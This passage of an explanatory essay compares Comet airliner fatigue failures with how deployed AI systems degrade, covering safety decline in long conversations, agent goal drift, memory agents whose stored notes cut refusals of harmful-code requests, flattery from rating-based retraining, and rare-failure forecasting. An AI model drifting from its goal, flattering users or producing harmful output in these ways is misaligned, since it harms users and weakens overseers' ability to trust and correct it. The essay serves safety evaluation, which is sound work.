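Most of the fall in safety came within the first six replies, whereas a fatigue crack usually grows slowly at first and quickly near the end. The experiment also had no long conversations with a harmless user, so it cannot separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of persistent pressure. Salmani and Lewis did find that safety kept falling in the later part of some conversations even as the simulated user's messages became milder. They take this as a sign that earlier concessions influence later replies, but caution that a mild message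 can still serve a harmful aim.

Experiments on ordinary tasks come closer to isolating the cause. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) found that models did 39 per cent worse on average when a user revealed a task bit by bit than when the user stated it all at once. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop in score ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B.

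The researchers then replayed the conversations with the same user messages, but replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. Among tasks with a right or wrong result, the change fixed about half of the failures but caused about 15 per cent of the successes to fail. In a smaller sample, filler as long as the original replies worked as well as the single word, so the shorter text was not the reason for the improvement.

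Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time. In 64 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements made no difference. How close the reply was to the end hardly mattered. The harm came from particular replies, unlike fatigue damage, which builds up a little with every cycle.

Longer conversations do not always reduce accuracy. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions and found that Phi-4 became more accurate as conversations grew longer, while Qwen2.5 became less accurate when the conversation contained misleading material.

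Developers can reduce the decline without waiting for a new kind of model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in long test conversations, with safe responses improving by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. It did not give the rates before and after, so the size of the remaining problem is unclear.

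That update also addressed the risk that a user reveals a harmful intention in one conversation and makes a related, innocent-looking request in another. Starting afresh removes the influence of bad text, but it also leaves the model without warnings it needs. OpenAI now has a model write short safety notes in rare, high-risk cases and keeps them for a limited time.

### Errors in long agent runs

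An agent is more likely to fail on a long task than on a short one even if nothing deteriorates. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and cannot correct mistakes. Its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the length *H* at which the chance of success has fallen to *s*:

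*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

With 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of a faultless run falls to one half after about 69 steps. With 99.9 per cent, it takes about 693. In both cases every step carries the same risk, whereas something like fatigue would require the risk to rise during the run.

Sinha and colleagues tested for this with a simple task. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake was below one half. The researchers also measured accuracy on individual turns, counting a turn as correct if the addition was right, even when the total was already wrong. This accuracy fell too, so the risk of a mistake at each step was rising.

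To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Even the largest models, which were nearly perfect with a clean record, did worse when it contained mistakes. But versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without such reasoning, removing the earlier turns reduced the effect.

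A fatigue crack remains until someone repairs or replaces the metal, whereas deleting text can undo this kind of decline at once. Aircraft software is a better comparison. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the Boeing 787's electrical power at regular intervals because a counter in the generator controls would overflow after 248 days of continuous running, and the aircraft could then lose all electrical power. Each day of continuous running brought the overflow closer, but switching the power off and on reset the counter to zero.

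Deleting an agent's history can sometimes worsen its performance. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models, mostly small or old, tasks of up to 32 steps. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, though early mistakes carrying forward may explain part of this fall. When Mittal shortened the history, performance declined faster, apparently because the agents lost their earlier working.

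Some breakdowns in long runs are sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to how full the model's context window was.

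An agent can also depart from the goal it was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents told to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, strayed from its goal to any extent. The other models then continued from GPT-4o-mini's record for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it. The affected models had not taken part in the first 30 steps, so the content of the record caused their drift, not the amount of work they had done.

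### Agents with a memory

The effects of a conversation on a model normally end with the conversation. But some agents store notes and use them in later tasks, so a change caused by use can last for months. These agents are the strongest counterexample to the argument that a system with fixed weights cannot wear out.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested a programming agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down reusable strategies. Before this, it had refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The model's weights did not change, and the strategies came from ordinary programming work.

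Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, studied the loss of accuracy over a longer period. They ran ten memory systems with six models for 50 to 200 sessions and regularly asked questions about earlier sessions. Accuracy generally fell, at rates that depended on the memory system. The researchers attribute the decline to four mechanisms:

- Each time the agent condenses its notes, it may drop a detail that it will need later.
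- Similar entries accumulate and crowd out the right one.
- A fact changes, but the agent goes on using the old version.
- Maintenance, such as replacing the model that writes the notes, causes the agent to lose facts it had kept.

The first two mechanisms get worse as sessions accumulate, so they are the closest thing to fatigue in a learned system. An outdated fact is a case of drift, and the loss after maintenance is a fault introduced by an update. All four may look like the same wrong answer to the user. Zhu and colleagues separate some of the causes by giving the agent the right entry from its notes, and then the relevant passage from the original conversation. If only the original passage produces the right answer, the agent lost the information when it wrote the notes.

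The comparison with metal is limited because an agent can improve with experience, while an ordinary cabin never gets stronger with more pressure cycles. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents that kept a growing memory did better than agents without one, and on two sets of web tasks their advantage grew as they completed more tasks.

The memory's contents can matter more than its size. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that neutral memories degraded agents' use of software tools in 5 to 12 per cent of cases, and biased memories in 38 to 83 per cent. A small proportion of biased entries did nearly as much harm as a full set. An operator can read a memory, edit it or switch it off. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), removing a contaminated memory substantially reduced unsafe behaviour.

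### Systems retrained on their own use

If a developer trains a model further on data from its users, the second premise is false, because use then affects the weights. For example, OpenAI reported that its GPT-4o update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

A change made by retraining still reaches users as an update. The developer chooses the data, trains a new version and decides whether to release it, so the obvious time to test it is before release. Retraining is more like metal fatigue if it is frequent and automatic, because each round may do a little harm that nobody notices.

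The closest experimental evidence comes from models trained on tasks they set themselves, without users. Shao and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models this way for 200 steps and measured their safety every ten steps, finding a gradual decline throughout. Training on real users' conversations could turn out better or worse, depending on what the users say and how the developer filters it.

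### When to check

Practitioners have not settled how often to check a deployed system. Rao and colleagues list as an open question whether checks should follow a schedule, respond to events, or do both. The answer depends on which of the four causes the check is meant to find.

The risk of fatigue failure grows with the number of cycles, so it makes sense to inspect an aircraft after a set number. A model with fixed weights and no memory is in the same condition for its billionth reply as for its first. Use does not make a latent defect more likely to cause a failure in the next reply, although more replies give the defect more chances to appear. Developers therefore have no reason to repeat a full safety test after every hundred million replies if nothing else has changed, but they have a strong reason to repeat it when they change the weights, the system prompt or the tools, or when a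 new group of people, such as schoolchildren or hospital staff, starts using the system.

Drift justifies checking a model by the calendar, with the frequency set by how fast its surroundings change. A model that predicts share prices may need a check every week, while one that reads printed text may go years without one. For an agent with a memory, the operator should schedule checks by the number of sessions or rewrites of the notes, much as an airline counts flights, and check again after replacing the model that maintains the notes. In a conversation, the operator should count exchanges, and the safeguard has to work during the conversation.

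Developers of a system that retrains itself should test every new version against both the previous version and the one they originally approved. If each version is only slightly less safe than the one before, each may pass the comparison with its predecessor while the losses in safety add up.

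## What trouble-free service proves about a fleet

By the time BOAC stopped its Comet services on 8 April 1954, the aircraft had flown almost 25,000 hours and some ten million miles. The inquiry treated 9,000 flying hours as about 3,000 pressurised flights. At that rate the entire fleet had made only about 8,300 flights, fewer than the 10,000 de Havilland expected from a single cabin. The fleet total also doesn't show how old each aircraft was or how much one cabin could differ from the next.

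### Scatter among cabins

Scatter is the spread in life among parts built to the same drawings and loaded in the same way. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report attributes some of it to slight differences between metal sheets of nominally the same thickness, and to the small regions of high stress that rivets and bolts create. The inquiry expected that when the general level of stress is high and lives are short, the longest life would be at least nine times the shortest. Most cabins would fall near the middle of the range, and only a few would be very weak or very strong. A single test cannot show where in the range its specimen lies.

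To see roughly how much this matters, suppose the strongest cabin lasts exactly nine times as long as the weakest. If the test specimen is in the middle, the strongest cabin lasts three times as long as the specimen and the weakest a third as long. The table gives the shortest and longest cabin lives on this basis for each of the two life tests, and also for a specimen at either extreme. For the tank test, it uses 2,500 service flights, which Walker thought equivalent to 3,060 in the tank. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the inquiry.

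| Life test | If the specimen was the weakest | If it was in the middle | If it was the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farnborough tank, about 2,500 flights | 2,500 to 22,500 | 830 to 7,500 | 280 to 2,500 |
| De Havilland, 1953, 18,000 cycles | 18,000 to 162,000 | 6,000 to 54,000 | 2,000 to 18,000 |

If the tank cabin is in the middle of the range, the range includes both the Elba aircraft, lost after 1,290 flights, and the Naples aircraft, lost after 900. If de Havilland's specimen is in the middle, the weakest cabin would last about 6,000 flights, well short of the company's target of 10,000. The 1953 test could not have supported that target even if its specimen had been a typical, untouched cabin.

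De Havilland replied that no Comet had then made more than about 800 flights. That is a fair answer on scatter, because 6,000 is more than seven times 800. But the proof tests had strengthened the specimen, and the tank result suggests that the weakest cabin would fail after about 830 flights. On that estimate, the oldest Comet was already close to the point of possible failure when the company began its life test in July 1953.

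### Why Walker and Tye disagreed

Walter Tye doubted the fatigue explanation because he treated the tank cabin's life as a fair average, which made two failures at about 1,000 flights seem unlikely. Walker did not find the three lives of 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights surprising, because the longest was just over three times the shortest and experience suggested that it could be up to nine times.

Tye asked how probable two early failures were, given the result of the tank test. He had some reason for doubt, because both losses lie near the bottom of the range in the table's middle column, where there should be few cabins. Walker assumed that all three cabins had failed for the same reason and asked whether such a spread was believable. On that assumption, the tank cabin was probably stronger than most, and a typical life was nearer 1,400 flights. But Tye doubted that the cause was the same,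 so Walker's argument could answer an objection to the fatigue explanation but couldn't prove that fatigue was the cause.

Tye's comparison also had a problem. The first aircraft to fail in a fleet tend to be the weak ones, so their lives should be shorter than average. The Farnborough engineers, however, could not know whether their specimen was weak or strong.

Lawyers pressed Walker on this point at the inquiry, according to The Press' *Comet Inquiry* (1954), a newspaper report of the hearing. The Air Registration Board's lawyer asked whether the tank test alone would have led him to expect a fatigue failure at 2,700 hours, roughly the age of the Naples aircraft. Walker replied that his team would probably not have agreed to let the aircraft keep flying. The pilots' lawyer then asked what safe life he would give a Comet cabin after a failure at 9,000 hours. He answered, "I shouldn't have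 thought it was worth flying at all." Someone deciding whether to ground a fleet can act on a much lower probability than a court needs to name the cause of an accident. Even on Tye's reading, the tank result was alarming enough to justify grounding the Comets.

Testing many cabins would measure the scatter, but the inquiry considered this virtually impracticable. A. J. Murphy, a professor of metallurgy at the University of Birmingham, recommended reducing the general level of stress instead. A structure under low stress can tolerate the small variations that occur in manufacture, whereas under high stress the builder has to guard against even the smallest departures from the ideal. Researchers later obtained several Comet fuselages for experiments. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) compared the cracks in one of them with results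 from earlier cabins.

### Why fleet hours mislead

Adding up the hours flown by different aircraft makes sense if every hour carries the same risk, but the risk of fatigue failure grows with use. A fleet of twenty-five aircraft with 1,000 hours each and a fleet of seven with 3,600 hours each have both flown about 25,000 hours. In the first fleet, each cabin has made about 330 flights, well short of the 830 at which the weakest might fail, so a clean record there is almost no evidence about fatigue. In the second, each cabin has made about 1,200 flights, and all are at risk.

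Because the risk of fatigue failure rises as an aircraft ages, a single failure rate per fleet hour is wrong for nearly every aircraft in the fleet. It is too high for new aircraft and too low for old ones, and it stays reassuringly low while most of the fleet is new.

An operator should therefore watch its most-used aircraft first, since they reach each new age before the others. This helps less when fatigue life varies widely between aircraft. The Naples aircraft broke up after 900 flights, although G-ALYU, later tested in the Farnborough tank, had made 1,230 without its cabin failing. If an intact aircraft is the strongest in the fleet, the weakest may last only a ninth as long. A life test on the ground gives better protection, provided that the test cabin is representative and always has several times as many simulated flights as the oldest aircraft in service has real ones.

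### What a clean record proves about software

In one respect, a record of trouble-free use is easier to interpret for an AI model than for an aircraft. A model with fixed weights and no memory does not age, and its copies are identical, so a developer can add up the uses of all of them. The developer still has to work out how many uses are enough.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

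(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower. A million trials without a failure put the rate below about three in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be far smaller, or zero, but a million trials are too few to establish that.

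The Comet's service record could have proved little even if the risk had been the same on every flight instead of rising as the cabins aged. By the same rule, if all 8,300 flights had been free of cabin failures, the rate could still have been one failure in about 2,800 flights. At that rate, hardly any cabins would have lasted 10,000 flights.

AI developers can easily overestimate *n*. A million replies to the same thousand prompts test a system well on those prompts but poorly on everything else users might type. Missed failures also weaken the result. If an automated grader catches only half of them, a million apparently clean replies put the failure rate below six in a million instead of three.

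For the most critical software, the required rates are far lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extravagant than it sounds, because it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

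*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the tester must already have observed a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one computer.

An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence needs less testing. But Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly all the confidence has to come from those reasons. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure, must essentially believe that claim before the test begins.

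A developer's record can be a reason for confidence. If each earlier product had the same unknown chance of meeting the target, and all *n* of them met it, the estimated chance for the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the estimate is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will miss the target. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the earlier ones in important ways. The same objection applies when an AI developer cites a series of trouble-free releases.

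Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose average time between failures grew less than fourfold while its total running time grew nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and each matters less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

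Mechanical engineers can also test a part under more stress than it will meet in service, as the Air Registration Board proposed for cabins in 1953. Software usually has no single quantity like pressure that a tester can raise. It fails on particular combinations of events, and a program that handles one difficult input may still fail on an easy-looking one.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their basic conclusion but noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up is right and whether the method of judging the outputs can be trusted. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking, for example, was wrong by a factor of 21, mostly because of the set-up, and more conversations would not have corrected the error. The lowest failure rate that can be demonstrated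 depends on the system and the evidence available. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common reading of their work that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A prompt that produced a safe reply may have come close to producing a dangerous one, and a count of failures does not record this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how close a prompt came by using its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Because the same prompt can produce different replies, one with an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent will usually look harmless in a test that tries it once.

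Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger service will receive worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the worst probability tends to grow with the number of prompts in a regular way, so that a small test can predict the result of a larger one. An invented example shows the calculation:

- In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01 per cent, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1 per cent.
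- The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in prompts has reduced the figure by a quarter.
- If the same reduction continues, the figure is 5.2 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 3.9 for the worst in 100,000.
- Converting back gives probabilities of about 0.6 and 2 per cent.

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest results and extend it. This is justified because the extremes of many different distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. That result comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for rare floods and gusts.

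For the main experiment, they had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely four Claude models were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. This takes little computation but misses harmful answers in other words. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on all the results, not just the highest. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

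In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information, such as the name of an ingredient. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

They also pointed out that a service can be dangerous even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful reply. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63 per cent.

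An error of up to a factor of ten is large, but a developer that has seen no failures can still use such a forecast to decide where to look. The more serious limitation is that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but this is hard to check before release.

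Another approach, called importance sampling, makes a rare failure more common and then corrects for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity to create a version more likely to give harmful replies. They sampled from this version to get enough failures to study, then calculated how likely the original model was to produce them. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail, but it estimates the risk for a given prompt, so the developer still has to know which prompts users will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) names two main difficulties in measuring such risks: a probability has no clear meaning without an explicit, reproducible distribution over possible texts, and severe failures may be too rare to sample directly.

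### Identical copies and staged release

Comet cabins varied in how long they lasted before fatigue broke them. This made a cabin's life hard to predict, but it also meant that the cabins would not all fail at once. When the weakest failed, the operator could ground the others. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so no copy is weaker than the rest and none fails early as a warning. A prompt that bypasses one copy's training can be used against every other copy the same day.

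Copies of a model can still behave differently. Because replies are partly random, a bad prompt may succeed on one copy and fail on another, though the odds are the same for both. Customers also add their own instructions, tools and safeguards. Agents that keep separate memories diverge with use, so a fleet of them has something like scatter, and the agents with the longest histories deserve attention first.

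Identical copies also have an advantage. When one copy of a model fails, the developer knows that every copy can fail in the same way under the same conditions, and a correction that works on one copy will work on the others. Engineers had to work out whether other Comets shared the weakness of a cabin that had failed.

A developer can also get early warning from a staged release, in which a small share of users get the new version first and the developer widens access if nothing goes wrong. All copies of the model are equally strong, but only a few are exposed at first. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and the new version gets one per cent of them for a day. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 100 times in the trial, and about 10,000 times a day after a full release. A much rarer fault will probably go unseen in the trial, as it would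 in a simulation of the same size. Jones and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on small trials alone, since a model may behave safely in a trial and still fail when it handles billions of requests.

Staged release also works only if someone recognises the failure. For example, the small group who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before its full release seemed to like it. The first users should also be a random sample, because volunteers may use a model differently from the public. Attackers may have no reason to target the model until access is wide. Finally, some faults appear only when something happens to all copies at once, such as a certain date arriving or a change to a website they all use, and a trial that ends before then will not find them.

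### Whether a second model helps

If identical copies fail together, an operator might have models from different developers check each other. Engineers have tried the same idea with ordinary software by having separate teams write versions of a program and comparing the outputs. Littlewood and Strigini reported that this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

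Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They agreed substantially, and more accurate models agreed more often. Two related Llama models agreed in 97 per cent of such cases. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed in 99.87 per cent, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

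Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a majority vote does not identify which one. The researchers attribute the vote's lower score to shared errors, though weaker models outvoting the best one may also have contributed.

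Other evidence is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and most of the errors that GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model were ones both repeated consistently when asked again. But the sample was small, and the tendency to pick the same wrong option was not statistically significant. Researchers are also still working out how to measure the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This measure captures both how often two models fail together and how often comparing their answers would miss the failure.

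All of these studies used questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous behaviour or attacks. They suggest that an operator should measure how often two models fail together before relying on one to check the other. If each model fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same use about once in 100 million uses. If the second model also fails in half of the cases where the first does, both will fail about once in 20,000 uses.

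Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on nearly perfect software. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, did not allow a safety case to assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants needed separate safety mechanisms to reach the required level of safety. For an AI agent that handles payments, a separate mechanism could be an ordinary program that blocks any transfer above a fixed sum, whatever the model outputs.

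## Inspecting aircraft for cracks before they become dangerous

A fleet record shows only failures that have already happened. Inspection means examining a machine for early signs of failure, so that the operator can repair it or take it out of service in time. It can protect an aircraft from fatigue if four conditions hold:

- A precursor exists. This is an observable state, such as a small crack, that comes before a failure and warns of it.
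- Inspectors know where to look and have a method that can find the precursor.
- Engineers know how fast the precursor grows and how large it can get before the structure fails.
- The detection window is longer than the interval between inspections. This window is the span of use between the moment an inspector could first find the precursor and the moment of failure.

Comet cabins cracked before they burst, and maintenance staff checked the aircraft often. But in early 1954 nobody knew where the cracks would start or how fast they would grow.

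### The checks before the two losses

Staff at London Airport completed a routine inspection of the Elba aircraft on 6 January 1954, four days before it broke up. The Naples aircraft had the same kind of check on 2 April, six days before it was lost. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, each aircraft then received a certificate of maintenance valid for 75 flying hours. Both had also passed proof tests in the preceding months.

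When the Naples aircraft reached Rome, staff found bolts lying loose in its left wing. The same number were missing from an inspection panel, and the remaining bolts were not tight. Lord Cohen concluded that inspectors had refitted the panel badly during the check on 2 April, but that this had not contributed to the accident. Even a faultless check would probably have missed the danger, since engineers did not yet suspect the main structure of the cabin.

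Comet engineers could deal with cracks when they knew where to look. Exhaust from the jet engines buffeted the skin near the rear of the cabin and caused small cracks. Once someone noticed the damage, engineers inspected every Comet, repaired the cracked skin and added rivets where the buffeting had loosened joints inside. The repaired areas gave no further trouble.

Inspectors had found cracks near the aerial windows but misjudged them. When de Havilland built the Elba aircraft, its staff discovered three small cracks in the plates that reinforced these windows. The chief inspector and the design department approved the usual remedy, drilling a 1/16-inch hole at the end of a crack to stop it spreading. This generally worked where stress was low, but the stress around the windows was much higher than the designers believed. Another crack, in the skin at a corner of the rear aerial window,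 had spread past one of its drilled holes by the time of the accident, although the fatal fracture did not start there.

### Cracks in another Comet

Engineers learned much more about the cracks from a later life test on another Comet, G-ALYR, which had made 747 pressurised flights. Atkinson and colleagues put its cabin in a water tank and raised the pressure to P about once every 65 seconds, without loading the wings. They stripped the paint from the corners of the openings, inspected them frequently, and watched growing cracks through an inverted periscope. When a crack seemed about to tear the cabin open, they repaired the opening.

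They saw the first crack after 5,248 cycles, counting the aircraft's earlier flights. By the end of the test, at 11,319 cycles, sixteen corners of nine windows and two escape hatches had cracks. All the cracks started at rivet holes, although the stress there was only about half that at the edge of the opening. A sharp-edged hole might have tripled the stress in the metal right around it, and rubbing between the parts probably added to the damage.

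Many of the cracks were about a quarter of an inch long when the team first saw them. They grew by about an inch in 500 cycles at first and reached one of the cabin's hoop-shaped frames at about 4.5 inches. Some stopped for a while when they hit a rivet hole at the frame, one of them for more than 1,800 cycles. Most cracks were critical at about 6.5 inches, meaning a few more cycles would have torn the cabin open.

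The critical length varied by location. At one escape hatch, a crack caused a failure when it was only 2.75 inches long. At a window in the rear of the cabin, another reached 7.1 inches and then grew to about 12 feet in a single cycle. Four cracks tore the cabin open before the testers could stop the test, either because they had misjudged the cracks' growth or because they could not watch more than two cracks at once.

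Atkinson and colleagues found that by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, that part of the cabin had used up about 90 per cent of the life it would have without repair. They doubted that inspectors would find such short cracks in normal service. Even in the test, the team missed one crack until it was 3.4 inches long. They recommended special inspection procedures and suggested partly pressurising the cabin during inspection to open up any cracks.

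The test also showed how hard it is to know where to look for cracks. The windows over the wing cracked first and most often, but no fatigue cracks appeared at the aerial windows, where the Elba aircraft had failed. Inspectors relying on this test alone could have concentrated on the wrong openings.

### How often to inspect

The G-ALYR results are enough to work out a rough inspection interval:

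1. The first crack took 794 cycles to grow from 0.2 inches, when the team found it, to the brink of failure.
2. Cracks grew about four times as fast in G-ALYU, the Comet from the 1954 water-tank test, which had wing loads as well as pressure. At that speed, 794 cycles become about 200 flights.
3. Halving this gives an interval of 100 flights, so that an inspector who overlooks the crack once has a second chance to find it.
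4. Comet flights averaged about three hours, so 100 flights correspond to about 300 flying hours.

The table applies the same calculation to five cracks from the test.

| Crack | Length when first seen | Test cycles left | Estimated flights left in service | Inspection interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First window, left side | 0.50 in | 417 | 100 | 160 hours |
| Fourth window, left side | 0.16 in | 725 | 180 | 270 hours |
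| Third window, left side | 0.20 in | 794 | 200 | 300 hours |
| Third window, right side | 1.62 in | 873 | 220 | 330 hours |
| Forward escape hatch, left side | 0.08 in | 2,682 | 670 | 1,000 hours |

The Comet's certificates of maintenance lasted 75 hours, or about 25 flights, so its checks were frequent enough on all of these figures. Cracks grew two to six times as fast in G-ALYU as in G-ALYR. Even if the crack with the shortest window had grown six times as fast, it would have left about 70 flights in which to find it, which gives an inspection interval of about 105 hours. However, the inspectors did not know where or how to look for the cracks.

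This conclusion depends on finding the cracks early. Paint could have hidden a crack until it was several inches long, and by then some cracks would have been close to failure. The cracks also grew at very different rates, and a few cracks from one cabin may not include the fastest-growing ones that could occur in a fleet.

### The crack that nobody could see

Fracture mechanics, the mathematical study of how cracks grow, developed largely after the Comet inquiry. *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* (Withey, 1997) used it to estimate that the crack in the Elba aircraft began at a defect about 0.1 millimetres across. A later lecture, *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019), gave the figure as 1.5 millimetres, based on electron microscope images of a replica of the fracture.

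The lecture used a standard equation for the growth of a crack of length *a* with each cycle *N*:

d*a*/d*N* = *A*(Δ*K*)⁵, where Δ*K* = Δ*σ*√(π*a*)

Here Δ*σ* is the range of stress in each cycle, and *A* is a constant for the material. Withey obtained *A* and the exponent of 5 from the cracks in G-ALYU and G-ALYR. Because the exponent is high, a crack grows 32 times as fast when its length quadruples or the stress range doubles. Most of the fatigue life therefore passes while the crack is very small.

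Adding up the crack's growth from 1.5 millimetres to its final length of 165 millimetres gives a life of 1,272 cycles, close to the 1,290 flights the aircraft had made.

This close agreement is partly luck, because the result is very sensitive to the inputs. The same equation gives about 2,300 cycles for an initial defect of 1 millimetre and about 830 for one of 2 millimetres. Withey also used a calculated skin stress of about 18,600 pounds per square inch, whereas the Farnborough engineers measured a general level of about 10,000. The lower figure would extend the calculated life to about 28,000 cycles, though stress near a window is higher than the general level.

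The shape of the growth curve is more reliable than the total. By Withey's figures, the crack reached a quarter of an inch after about 89 per cent of its life, with about 145 flights left. This is consistent with the 90 per cent that Atkinson and colleagues reported, but does not independently confirm it, because both results rely on the same tests.

The Elba aircraft passed its last proof test 474 flying hours, or about 160 flights, before it broke up. By this equation, the crack was roughly a quarter of an inch long at the time of the test, much too short to burst the cabin.

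According to Withey, the crack grew out of sight under a reinforcing plate, and the original defect was probably hidden beneath a bolt head. Frequent visual checks of the right window would therefore also have missed the crack, unless inspectors had removed the plate or used a method that could find cracks beneath it. Inspections every 75 hours would have been frequent enough to catch visible cracks, but the one that probably destroyed the aircraft was hidden.

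### Safe-life, fail-safe and damage-tolerant design

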